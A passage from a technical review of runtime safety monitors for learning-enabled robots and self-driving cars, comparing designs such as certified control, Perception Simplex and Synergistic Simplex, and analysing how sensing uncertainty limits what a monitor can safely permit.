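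Across 1,600 simulated episodes, the share without a collision rose from 17% to 69%. In a simpler version where the gripper moved without rotating, the share rose from 19% to 78%. The robot also completed more tasks, partly because it no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the objects it needed. The filter sometimes pushed the gripper into positions that were rare in the controller's training data, and the controller then behaved erratically.

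The proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and enclosed all of it. The failure rate is still 22% to 31%, and Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to mistakes in identifying or enclosing the obstacle. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

Information about the surroundings also becomes outdated. Vision-language models are often too slow to run at every step, so several filters identify the obstacles only once, at the start. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, tested the effect of this by adding moving obstacles to the same simulated tasks. On average, the robot collided in 76% of episodes without a filter and in 71% with a filter that used the obstacle's exact starting position throughout. Their own filter, KNOWS, updates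 every position 20 times a second and reduced collisions to 27%. When the obstacles were stationary, the robot collided slightly more often with KNOWS (27%) than with the filter that used the exact starting position (21%).

KNOWS has to exempt the object the robot is reaching for from its limits, because a robot cannot pick up a bowl without touching it. It identifies this object using part of the controller's internal calculations, which indicates where in the image the controller is attending to. If no object clearly stands out, KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle.

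In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes the constraint as text, such as "avoid the milk box", without converting it to geometry. In one task, an arm has to move a block past the named objects. The controller ignores the constraint, so without a filter it always completed the task but collided with a named object in 76% of scenes. With the filter working from camera images, the collision rate fell to 46% and the completion rate fell to 40%.

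Given exact positions instead of images, the filter completed 60% of tasks but still had collisions in 46% of scenes, so poor vision was not the main cause of the collisions. The filter does respond to the text. In another test, when the controller headed straight for an object, the arm touched it in 26% of scenes if the text said to avoid it and in 74% if the text did not mention it. When the objects were new to the filter, the arm touched the forbidden one in 52% of scenes.

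Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models to judge from pictures whether the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate model overall detected only 56% of the failures. Another detected 86%, but it also reported a failure in 64% of the pictures without one. A monitor that relied on any of these eleven models would either miss many failures or often stop the robot needlessly, though newer models may well do better.

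### Which signals may loosen a limit?

One objection to adapting is that it enlarges the trusted base, the set of components that must work correctly for the safety guarantee to hold. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor raises its speed limit from 0.25 to 1 m/s whenever a neural network detects nobody nearby. If the network misses one person in a thousand and the robot meets 200 people a day, it will drive too fast near someone about once every five days. Safety now depends on a network that nobody can verify, even if the monitor's own rule is ten lines long and proven correct.

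A good solution is to let any signal tighten a limit but only a verified signal loosen it. If the network can only lower the limit below 0.25 m/s, missing a person leaves the robot at a speed that was already safe, and a false detection only wastes time.

The monitor allows only commands that both the verified rule and the unverified signal permit. Every command it allows therefore satisfies the verified rule, so the original proof still holds, however wrong the signal is.

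However, the sets may have no command in common, for instance if a language model forbids stopping on a carpet just when a person steps in front of the robot. The monitor then has to ignore the signal and brake. Tightening can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there may be hit from behind. In such cases, the monitor should let the unverified signal slow the car only gently.

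Brunke and colleagues' filter follows the rule. Its collision limits are always active, and the language model can only add forbidden regions or slow the arm. Some other designs don't follow it. For example, KNOWS loosens its limits by exempting an object, and it uses the controller it is supposed to guard to choose that object. If the controller mistakenly reaches for a vase, KNOWS may stop protecting the vase. Park and colleagues reduce this risk by exempting nothing when the signal is unclear, but a controller can give a clear signal for the wrong object. A designer could also limit exemptions to a list of objects the robot is allowed to touch.

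TaxiNet's monitor also loosens a limit, although less obviously. The aircraft would be safe under manual control, but the neural network may steer whenever the learned monitor raises no alert. If the monitor misses a dangerous condition, as its first version missed skid marks, nothing else keeps the aircraft on the runway. The learned monitor would be an extra precaution if a separate verified rule used satellite positioning to take over near the runway's edge.

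Under this rule, unverified signals can never recover the time the delivery robot loses in the empty corridor, because that requires a higher limit. To raise the limit, engineers need a signal they can trust, such as one from a laser scanner certified for protecting people. An unverified signal can protect against additional dangers, but without a guarantee. If the language model overlooks the laptop, nothing stops the robot from carrying the cup over it. A manufacturer who promises that the robot will never spill water on electronics therefore has to include the language model in the trusted base for that promise, even though the promise about collisions does not depend on the model.

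*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* similarly recommends using large neural networks to assist and independent checks to make the final decision. It also recommends that a perception component report "unknown" when it is uncertain and specify how long its answer remains valid. A monitor can then return to the stricter limit when the answer expires.

A monitor must leave a larger margin when a signal is old, even if the signal is trustworthy. At 1 m/s, the delivery robot must keep 1.30 m from the nearest person. If the distance measurement is 0.2 seconds old, the person may have come 0.32 m closer and the robot may have moved 0.2 m toward them, so the monitor has to require a measured distance of 1.82 m.

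## Should the monitor do its own perception?

A monitor needs reliable signals. On a road, the most important signal is whether something is in the way, and it usually comes from perception software that nobody can verify. Engineers have tried making the main controller supply evidence that the road is clear, giving the monitor some simple perception of its own, and letting it use only those outputs of the main software that do not weaken the monitor's guarantee.

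### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues want a car's monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the main controller's command is dangerous. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents, rather than just making them less severe, in a wide range of typical conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor, which interprets the sensor readings itself, cannot be all three.

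A monitor can have any two of three properties: verifiability, sensitivity and tolerance. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. Real systems make less extreme compromises. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, uses radar to detect a car close ahead, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances, uses the car's full perception system, so it can be both tolerant and sensitive, but that system is too complex to verify.

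Jackson and colleagues use snow to illustrate the problem. A laser scanner measures distances by timing the reflections of light pulses, and in snowfall some pulses bounce off the flakes. Suppose a monitor brakes whenever at least 10% of the pulses come back from within the car's stopping distance. It will miss a motorcycle that reflects only 8% of them. Lowering the threshold to 5% lets the monitor detect the motorcycle, but if snowflakes reflect 6% of the pulses, the car will brake on an empty road. To avoid both mistakes, the monitor has to distinguish flakes from motorcycles, and Jackson and colleagues expect the software for this to be too complex to verify.

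### A theorem or a judgement?

This argument is a judgement about current methods, not a theorem. In a 2020 version, Jackson and colleagues wrote that a conventional monitor "fails to satisfy all three properties", but a year later they wrote only that it was unlikely to satisfy them. A theorem would also need exact definitions of "typical conditions" and "small and simple enough" to verify, and the argument leaves both terms inexact.

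Part of the argument is also out of date, because the snow-filtering program in the experiments is no longer too long to verify. It has about 2,000 lines, including the libraries it uses, and AI agents have since verified the xv6 kernel, which is longer.

Deciding what to prove about the program is harder. It labels a laser reading as snow if unusually few other readings are near it. Engineers could prove that the program counts nearby readings correctly, but not that an isolated reading comes from a snowflake rather than the tip of a branch, because snow, like a pedestrian, has no mathematical definition to use in the proof.

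Engineers therefore face this dilemma whenever safety depends on a distinction that nobody can define. They can avoid it by finding a safety condition that does not need the distinction.

### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues' solution, certified control, leaves perception to the main controller. The controller sends the monitor each command in a certificate, along with sensor readings that show the command is safe and, if necessary, an interpretation of those readings, such as where the lane lines are. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose which ones to submit but cannot alter or invent any. As in Sha's sorting example, checking the answer is easier than finding it.

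A laser pulse that returns from 40 metres away shows that nothing solid blocked its path for 40 metres. If enough such pulses are spread across the lane, no large object can be standing in it. The controller removes the readings it considers snow and submits the rest in rows. The monitor projects them onto an imaginary upright plane at the car's stopping distance and makes three checks:

- Distance: every reading comes from at least the stopping distance away.
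- Spread: each row extends almost to both edges of the lane, and the rows cover the required height.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring readings in a row, and between neighbouring rows, are no larger than a set maximum.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 cm in both directions. Any part of the lane that is more than 20 cm wide and 20 cm high then contains at least one reading. If a box 30 cm wide and 30 cm high stood within the stopping distance, it would have blocked at least one of the submitted pulses. That pulse would have returned from the box, and its reading would have failed the distance check. If all three checks succeed, there is no such box. (The actual vertical limit is slightly larger, because the readings in a row need not be at exactly the same height.)

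The monitor does not need to recognize snow. Removing scattered flakes leaves small holes, which are acceptable. If the controller misclassifies a branch as snow and removes it, the hole is too large and the monitor rejects the certificate.

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti-like paper in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificates as long as there was enough clear space ahead. When they used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and altered the controller to filter them out, the monitor rejected the certificates. The confetti test worked only with suitable filter settings, and they report no error rates, so the trials show that the design can work but not how reliably.

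The monitor has 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and only 98 were written specially to produce the certificate. Still, a monitor that used the same libraries to filter snow would have to include them in its trusted base. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the checks correctly, and used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to confirm the argument about gaps for rows of up to 100 readings.

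### Does the monitor need the certificate?

A conventional monitor could make the same three checks without a certificate. It could discard every reading within the stopping distance, whether it came from a snowflake or a branch, and check whether the remaining readings are dense enough. A valid certificate contains only distant readings, and adding the other distant readings can only shrink the gaps. This monitor would therefore accept the command whenever a valid certificate exists, and it would need only one comparison per reading instead of a snow filter.

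For large objects in snow, a conventional monitor can therefore be simple and still be about as tolerant and sensitive as certified control. Engineers can avoid the dilemma in the example that was meant to illustrate it. Jackson and colleagues say that the division of work between controller and monitor is what matters, and that their checks are not especially new.

This division is more useful when the answer is hard to find, as with lane lines. The controller submits a camera image and two curves. The monitor checks that the curves are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on an American freeway), and that they match visible markings in the image. Jackson and colleagues tested this on recordings from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and the monitor caught several wrong lane estimates. It also rejected some images in which other cars hid the lines or the paint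 had faded.

A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. Jackson and colleagues added laser readings to the certificate so that the monitor could check whether the lines lie on the ground. When they raised one strip of tape above the floor, the monitor rejected it, although it looked like an ordinary lane line from the camera's position. But the controller supplied the position of the ground without evidence, so the software that finds the ground had to remain in the trusted base.

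### What a certificate cannot show

A tall, thin pole can stand between two laser beams without blocking either, and the gaps between beams widen with distance. If the scanner's rows are 2 degrees apart, they are 35 cm apart at 10 metres and more than a metre apart at 30 metres, so a log lying across the road could fit between them. Engineers have to accept the wider gaps, buy a better scanner or make the car drive more slowly.

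Harmless objects are a problem for tolerance. A paper bag can leave the same hole in the readings as a falling rock. Even if the controller recognises the bag, it has no evidence that a simple monitor could check, so the car brakes. Certified control therefore avoids the dilemma for snow but not for paper bags.

The monitor also brakes on a clear road if a bug keeps the controller from producing a certificate. Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but concede that this is a problem when braking is itself dangerous.

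They also exclude controllers that use a single neural network to turn sensor readings directly into steering commands, because such a network produces no reasons that a monitor could check. This is less of an obstacle for the laser certificate, since a separate program could select the distant readings.

Their model car also did not sign its laser readings. Timing tests suggest that signing would be practical with a secret key shared by the scanner and the monitor. Signing and checking 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds that way, compared with half a second using RSA, a common public-key method.

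Certificates are best at confirming that something is there. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), a monitor uses simple image processing to check the signs that a locomotive's AI reports in a rail yard. It can catch signs that the AI misreads, but not signs that it misses. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems* (2024) therefore adds a separate shield for missed detections. The paper also shows a genuine sign that the image-processing check rejected. The laser certificate can show that something is absent only because a pulse cannot pass through a solid object.

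### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the monitor its own perception, which only has to determine how far away an object is and which part of the road it blocks. It does not have to identify the object as a pedestrian or a truck. They chose this task after reviewing four fatal crashes in which the software had failed to detect something in the car's path or had ignored it.

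The monitor uses a laser scanner whose beams are stacked one above another. When two neighbouring beams hit flat ground, the line between the points they hit is horizontal. If the next beam hits an upright object, the line to that point tilts upwards. The program reports an obstacle when the tilt changes by more than 10 degrees from one pair of points to the next.

This rule is simple enough to analyse. Suppose two beams hit an upright object. The tilt goes from 0 degrees on the ground in front of the object, through one intermediate value, to 90 degrees between the two points on it. The two changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, and the program cannot classify the object as ground. If only one beam hits the object, detection depends on the angle. Bansal and colleagues used this to calculate how tall an object must be at each distance to guarantee detection.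 They then extended the analysis to sloping ground, tilted surfaces and measurement errors.

The guaranteed detection range determines how fast the car may drive. If D is the distance available for stopping, a the braking rate and L the longest computing delay, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In the simulation, the brakes could slow the car at 7.5 m/s², the delay was 0.01 seconds, and the monitor had to detect objects at least 0.75 m high. The formula gave a top speed of 17.71 m/s, just under 40 mph. At that speed, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. Beyond that distance, the scanner's beams are too far apart to guarantee that the program detects the object, even though the scanner's range is 100 metres. A denser scanner would guarantee detection farther away, but doubling the stopping distance to 42 metres would raise the top speed only to about 25 m/s.

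Bad weather lowers the limit. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb that haze cuts a scanner's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. At a range of 10 metres, the car could drive at about 12 m/s. At 1 metre, there would be no guarantee, because the method needs a point on the ground to start from and the lowest beam in the simulation first reaches the ground 3.9 metres from the car. The car would also need other software to measure how far its scanner currently reaches.

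### When Perception Simplex brakes

The monitor compares the obstacles it detects with those the main software has detected. If the main software has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping, the monitor brakes the car to a full stop. If the main software has detected the obstacle, the monitor leaves the decision to that software.

Perception Simplex protects against missed obstacles but not against main software that detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway. Suppose a deer jumps in front of the car and the main software misses it. The monitor brakes, but if the main software then detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the car goes on to hit the deer. Bansal and colleagues defend this because hitting the deer may be better than hitting another vehicle, and the monitor cannot determine which is worse.

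Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's cars, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these. The researchers inspected the remaining 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the object or off to one side, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two parts. Many of the 7,565 observations are of the same vehicle or person in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if they were independent. Independent observations would show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 2,500.

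In another 2,400 simulations, a car approached a stationary vehicle. Below 17.71 m/s, when the main software missed the vehicle, a car with the monitor did as well as one that braked fully from the start. Above that speed, it had more collisions.

The proof covers missed obstacles but not false alarms, so the car could still brake for an obstacle that does not exist. It applies only to the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not to the parts of the program that filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects.

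Ferreira and colleagues consider a simple laser signal too crude for emergency braking. A car may have to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle, and a laser scanner cannot tell them apart. Stopping for everything would be safe but would make the car much less useful. Bansal and colleagues reply in effect that a car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. Both are right, because a monitor can detect hazards without recognising objects, but it often has to recognise them to avoid braking unnecessarily.

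### Synergistic Simplex

A monitor without lane information may brake for a car parked beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex*, which shares some authors with Perception Simplex, avoids this by letting the monitor use the main software's lane detection. If the main software misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, the monitor brakes as before. If the missed obstacle is in a neighbouring lane, the monitor only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles farther to the side.

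Safety standards normally forbid a monitor from depending on unverified software. To show when such dependence is acceptable, the researchers draw a diagram of the driving software, with arrows from each part to the parts that use its output. They call a part independent of the obstacle detector if no path of arrows leads from either to the other. If only the obstacle detector fails, an independent lane detector still works, and so does the monitor that relies on it, so the original guarantee against a missed obstacle still holds.

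The monitor must not use upstream outputs, meaning those that feed into the obstacle detector. Suppose a program cleans up the camera images before the obstacle detector receives them and accidentally erases a pedestrian. The detector then misses the pedestrian, and a monitor that uses the same images may too. If f₃ is the probability that the monitor also misses the pedestrian, and f₁ is the probability that this then leads to an accident, the erasure causes an accident with probability f₁ × f₃. In Perception Simplex, that probability is zero because the monitor never uses the cleaned images.

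The researchers also exclude downstream outputs, which depend on the obstacle detector. Feeding these back to the monitor would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

Using lane detection has a price if both detectors fail at once. Suppose a wrong lane estimate causes an accident half the time, a missed obstacle causes one 80% of the time, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the monitor half the time. The formulas then give the following probabilities of an accident when both detectors have failed:

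| Design | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 90% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 70% |
| Perception Simplex | 50% |

The researchers point out that neither design guarantees safety if lane detection fails, since the car may drift into oncoming traffic. But Synergistic Simplex also gives up protection that Perception Simplex keeps. If a truck is standing in the road and the lane estimate is off by one lane, Perception Simplex still brakes for the truck, whereas Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator. Synergistic Simplex also breaks the rule that an unverified signal may tighten a limit but never loosen it.

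### Fewer unnecessary stops in simulation

The researchers tested the design in simulation with a parked obstacle. To make the main software miss it, they recorded the car's commands on an empty road and replayed them. They ran each design ten times with the obstacle in the car's lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

With the obstacle in its own lane, the unmonitored car crashed every time. Both monitors prevented every collision, but neither monitored car finished the route because each run ended when the car stopped. With the obstacle in the neighbouring lane, the route completion rate was 0.1 with Perception Simplex and 0.7 with Synergistic Simplex. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The monitored cars took about 15 seconds to finish, compared with 10.5 seconds without a monitor.

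No car collided in the neighbouring-lane test, even without a monitor, so the test measures tolerance, not safety. Perception Simplex completed one route in ten, which shows how much its unnecessary braking can matter.

In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can also send the missed obstacle's location to the main controller and request a new plan before braking. The monitor accepts the plan if it meets the safety limits and brakes otherwise. In a different simulator, with a planner that can use such information, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The planner succeeded when it began to change lanes before the car reached the monitor's braking zone.

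No test combined both kinds of communication in one car. TransFuser++, the driving network in the first simulator, cannot accept information from the monitor, so the test in that simulator covered only the use of lane detection.

### Assumptions about obstacles, sensors and independence

Both designs assume that obstacles stand still. The guarantee also covers vehicles moving away, and the researchers conclude that it applies to highways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. That is doubtful, because cars also cut in from neighbouring lanes, and the top speed in the Perception Simplex simulation was below 40 mph, too slow for most highways. In a city, a pedestrian can step off the kerb, and Synergistic Simplex may ignore a person on the pavement whom the main software has missed.

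Synergistic Simplex also assumes that all sensors work, so its guarantee holds only if a separate device detects a broken scanner and stops the car while it can still brake safely.

The assumption of independence is the weakest. TransFuser++ is a single network that produces both the lane estimates and the list of obstacles from camera images and laser readings. The paper states that these two outputs are independent. That may be true under the definition, since neither output feeds into the other. But such networks normally process the sensor data in shared layers first. A fault in those layers can corrupt both outputs at once, and the monitor then receives a faulty lane estimate.

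The researchers barred upstream outputs because of this same danger. Their definition does not rule it out, because it covers only paths between the two detectors and not a common source. A stricter rule would require the two detectors to share no unverified software. Separate programs would meet this rule, although glare or heavy rain could still cause errors in both.

Engineers could also get the lane's position from a map and satellite positioning, or have the monitor check the lane estimate with a certificate like the one Jackson and colleagues designed.

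### Three designs on the same road

The differences are easiest to compare in particular situations. The table shows what each design's rules imply:

| Situation | Certified control | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main software misses a stationary truck ahead | Brakes | Brakes | Asks for a new plan or brakes |
| Main software detects the truck but drives at it | Brakes | Does not intervene | Does not intervene |
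| Main software detects a large paper bag | Brakes | Does not intervene | Does not intervene |
| Main software misses a car parked beside the lane | Drives on | May brake | Releases the accelerator |
| Light snow on a clear road | Drives on if the gaps are small | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Main software misses the truck and misplaces the lane | May check the wrong strip of road | Brakes | May not brake |

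Certified control gives the broadest protection against large objects, because it checks the command itself and not just whether the main software has detected the object. But it depends on knowing where the lane is. Perception Simplex is the best of the three when lane detection is unreliable. Synergistic Simplex suits roads with many harmless objects beside the lane, provided the lane estimate comes from a separate source.

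### Monitors that look for errors in learned perception

None of these designs can distinguish a paper bag from a rock. For dangers that depend on what an object is, engineers can keep the learned perception software and add a monitor that estimates when that software is wrong.

Ferreira and colleagues sort such monitors by what they examine. Some are built into the neural network, which is trained to estimate its own uncertainty. Others are separate programs that check the network's input, the activity of its artificial neurons or its output. A monitor that checks the input might detect water drops on the lens. One that checks the output might flag an error when a detected pedestrian keeps vanishing and reappearing in successive video frames. Still other monitors compare the network's output with data from a second camera or a laser scanner. This comparison can check where an object is but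 not what it is.

Ferreira and colleagues found too many conflicting results to say which methods work best. An earlier comparison by members of the same group found that several performed poorly, although the original papers had reported good results. One reason is that many monitors detect unusual inputs instead of wrong answers. A network may handle an unusual scene correctly and still miss a pedestrian in an ordinary one, so these monitors produce many false alarms and miss many errors.

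Missed objects are especially hard to catch because the network gives no sign that anything is wrong. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks a laser-based detector's internal activity over several frames. This monitor recognised failures better than an otherwise similar one that examined one frame at a time. A detector's internal signals can look normal even when it misses a person, so the monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) also uses a foundation model to judge whether the detector's reading of the scene makes sense.

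These methods may improve both tolerance and sensitivity, but the monitor becomes another neural network that nobody can verify. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tests monitors on aircraft that land by camera. It says that the methods come from separate research communities and that each covers only part of the risk.

False alarms remain a serious limit. *EvoEye* (2026) compares monitors for driving software, each allowed false alarms in at most 1% of safe frames. At that rate, a monitor that checks ten times a second would raise about six false alarms a minute. A simple rule based on the time left before a collision detected none of the unsafe frames in one driving scenario and 1.6% in another. FusionMonitor, the project's own monitor, did best. When the researchers required ten warnings in a row to suppress brief false alarms, it detected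 34.7% of unsafe situations.

A monitor like this is useful as an additional warning, but it cannot replace a verified check for large obstacles. It also needs a safe response when it raises an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues report that most systems either hand control to a person, who may not react in time, or brake hard, which can be dangerous on a highway.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to avoid both by changing the commands so that the car stays safe despite the perception error. The researchers ask that the correction interfere as little as possible, to rule out solutions that simply stop the car. They admit that it is not obvious how to measure interference.

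## How much can a monitor permit when it is unsure of its surroundings?

If a monitor can't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one, it has to treat them the same way. When a command is safe in only one of them, the monitor must either permit it in both, which is a mistake in the dangerous situation, or block it in both, which restricts the system needlessly in the safe one.

Suppose the delivery robot's scanner reliably detects obstacles up to 2 m away. At 2 m/s the robot needs 1.6 m to stop on a dry floor but 2.6 m on a wet one, so that speed is safe only on the dry floor. If its sensors give the same readings on both floors, no rule can allow 2 m/s on one and forbid it on the other. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the monitor would sometimes forbid 2 m/s on the dry floor and sometimes allow it on the wet one.

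### The price of ambiguity

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend this argument to situations that look only partly alike. Their result is

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

- ᾱ is the risk: the probability that the monitor permits an unsafe command when the situation is dangerous.
- β is the uselessness: the probability that the monitor withholds the command when the situation is safe.
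- δ is the distinguishability, which mathematicians call total variation distance. It is the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of anything the monitor might observe. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both, and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

On a dry floor, the monitor permits 2 m/s with probability 1 − β. Its decision depends only on what it observes, so this probability is at most δ lower on a wet floor. The monitor therefore wrongly permits 2 m/s on a wet floor with probability at least 1 − β − δ.

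If δ is 0.1 and the monitor must permit the command 95% of the time when it is safe, the risk is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.85. To reduce the risk to 1% and still meet the 95% requirement, the robot needs sensors with a δ of at least 0.94.

If the robot now has a moisture sensor that reports "wet" on 90% of wet floors and 5% of dry ones, δ is 0.85. The obvious rule is to permit 2 m/s whenever the sensor reports "dry". This rule has a risk of 10% and a uselessness of 5%, which add up to the minimum of 15%. A different rule could exchange one kind of error for the other, but only better sensing could reduce the total.

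Taking more readings improves sensing if their errors are independent. A majority vote over three readings lowers the risk to 2.8% and the uselessness to 0.7%. But if the danger is a film of oil that the sensor cannot detect, δ stays at 0 however many readings the robot takes.

The risk in the formula applies only when the situation is dangerous. If one floor in a thousand is wet, a risk of 0.85 means about one wrong permission per 1,200 floors. A manufacturer might accept that rate if the mistakes spill parcels, but not if they injure people.

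### Three ways to stay safe anyway

A machine with poor sensors can still be safe under the formula, and Wan and colleagues describe three ways to achieve this. Engineers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by keeping the robot in a building whose floors are always dry. The monitor can also permit only commands that are safe in every situation it cannot exclude. At 1.7 m/s the delivery robot can stop within 2 m even on a wet floor, so not knowing whether the floor is wet lowers its permitted speed by only 0.3 m/s. If no command is safe in all the remaining situations, the backup controller takes over.

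Poor sensing makes a monitor that works this way more restrictive, but no less safe. Each situation that its sensors rule out may let it permit more commands, and never fewer.

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measured this effect in a simulation of a car approaching someone crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider, and may be heading for any of nine places. An ordinary filter guards against every possible movement the whole time. Hu's filter uses the person's movements to estimate which type they are and where they are going, and stops guarding against possibilities that have become unlikely. In 1,000 runs against a simulated person trained to cause collisions, the car with Hu's filter stayed safe in 94.3% and completed its task in 99.8%. With the ordinary filter, the figures were 77.7% and 37.6%.

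Inference probably does not explain the whole difference. An exact worst-case filter would keep the car safe in every run that began inside its safe set, so the 77.7% may partly reflect errors in the neural network that approximated the filter.

A filter that relies on inference can also fail because the inference is wrong. In a further 20,000 runs, Hu's filter failed 438 times, and in 338 of those failures the person did something the estimate had excluded. Hu therefore added a check at the start of each encounter that predicts whether the estimate will be reliable. If it predicts otherwise, a driver or a more cautious filter takes over. Among encounters that passed the check, failures fell to 107 in 20,000. The resulting guarantee of 99.2% safety holds only for people who behave like the simulated one.

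Engineers also have to choose sensors that can establish whether a command is safe. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority*, a companion paper (Wan, Du and colleagues, 2026), shows that being able to tell two particular states apart is not enough to certify a command. In one of its examples, which uses made-up but realistic values, a machine may restart only if a gap inside it is wide enough. Sensors that measure the slope of the gap's surface can distinguish two states with differently shaped surfaces after about eight measurements. But they can never show that the restart is safe, because the whole gap might be evenly narrower without any change in slope. Devoting 0.23% of the measuring effort to a full scan solves this, although certification then takes 127 measurements.

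### Several best monitors instead of one

With full observation, there is always a single most permissive monitor, because the union of safe sets is safe. This argument fails when the monitor cannot observe everything.

Suppose the SAPHARI robot's monitor can lock the gripper and limit the speed, but has no box sensor. It can leave the gripper free and keep the robot slow, in case there is a box on the base. Or it can lock the gripper while the base is empty and let the robot drive fast. Both designs are safe, but a monitor that allowed everything either design allows would let the robot load a box and then drive fast. Without the gripper and box sensors described earlier, engineers have to decide whether loading or speed matters more.

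Researchers in supervisory control have known about this problem for decades. *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Komenda, Lin and van Schuppen, 2019) explains that a supervisor can enforce a set of behaviours only if it is "observable", meaning roughly that histories which look alike never require different decisions. Combining two observable sets can produce one that is not observable, so although maximal solutions exist, there may be several. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula with δ = 0 is a statistical version of this older condition. They add a penalty for situations that look only partly alike.

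A stricter condition can restore a unique solution. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) introduces one that is preserved under unions, so a single largest solution exists. However, this condition can exclude some behaviour that a safe supervisor could have allowed.

Keeping track of which situations are still possible can also take too much computation. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) considers an aircraft that is landing while vehicles move on the ground. The usual method updates the possible states after each observation. This is practical when the uncertainty consists only of known probabilities or only of choices without probabilities, but not when a model contains both, as with a noisy sensor and a driver who might do anything.

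### When the planner tries again

Many planners propose another command when a monitor rejects one. This is harmless if the monitor's test is always correct, but it can defeat a statistical test.

Suppose every available command is unsafe, and the monitor tests each one with a separate noisy measurement that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands. The chance that it rejects ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the planner has about a 0.40 chance of getting an unsafe command accepted within ten attempts. Within 50 attempts, the chance is 0.92. This can happen with any planner that keeps trying commands until the monitor accepts one, even if the planner is not malicious.

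These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the test is wrong about either all the commands or none of them, retrying adds no risk. If it is never wrong about more than one command, ten attempts raise the risk to 50% and twenty make an error certain. The error rate for single commands therefore does not alone determine how safe the machine is.

A monitor can certify a whole set of commands at once. It works out the set from its own observations, and engineers limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe command. The planner may then search the set for any length of time. Wan and colleagues prove that the worst possible planner executes an unsafe command with exactly the probability that the set contains one, so no weaker condition gives the same protection against every planner.

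The monitor estimates a range that very probably contains the true state and permits only commands that are safe throughout that range. For example, if the delivery robot measures 3 m to the nearest obstacle and the true distance is at least 2.9 m with 99.9% probability, the monitor permits only commands that would be safe at 2.9 m. One bad measurement could make several of these commands unsafe, but the probability of such a measurement is 0.1% whether the planner tries one command or fifty. The formula-based monitors described earlier work this way when they check every command against the same measured state.

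The monitor's uncertainty range has to cover all the variables together. If 13 variables each have a 95% range and their errors are independent, the probability that all 13 ranges are correct is only 51%. The range also has to hold for the whole trip. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so an error probability of one in a million per check can add up to 3.6% an hour.

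### Replacing the main controller

With a certified set, the main controller can be retrained or replaced, even during a trip, without a new safety argument. A worse controller makes the backup take over more often, but it does not raise the limit on the risk. This holds under four conditions:

- The main controller can reach the motors only through the monitor.
- The main controller's reports may shrink the set but never add an unsafe command to it, even if the controller reports high confidence.
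- The backup controller and the definition of a safe command remain valid whichever controller is in use.
- The estimated range is as reliable with the new controller as with the old one.

Some of the designs described earlier fail one of these conditions. KNOWS fails the second, because the main controller's signals decide which object it exempts. Certified control accepts sensor readings chosen by the controller, which is safe only if no choice of readings can make a dangerous command pass. Hu's guarantee may not hold for a new controller, because it is based on runs with a particular controller. A different driving style could bring the car into encounters where its estimates are less reliable.

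### Confidence in the assumptions

A monitor can also estimate how likely it is that the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose this in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The vehicle's safety proof assumes, among other things, that it responds to commands as the model predicts and that the sonar software measures distances within a known error.

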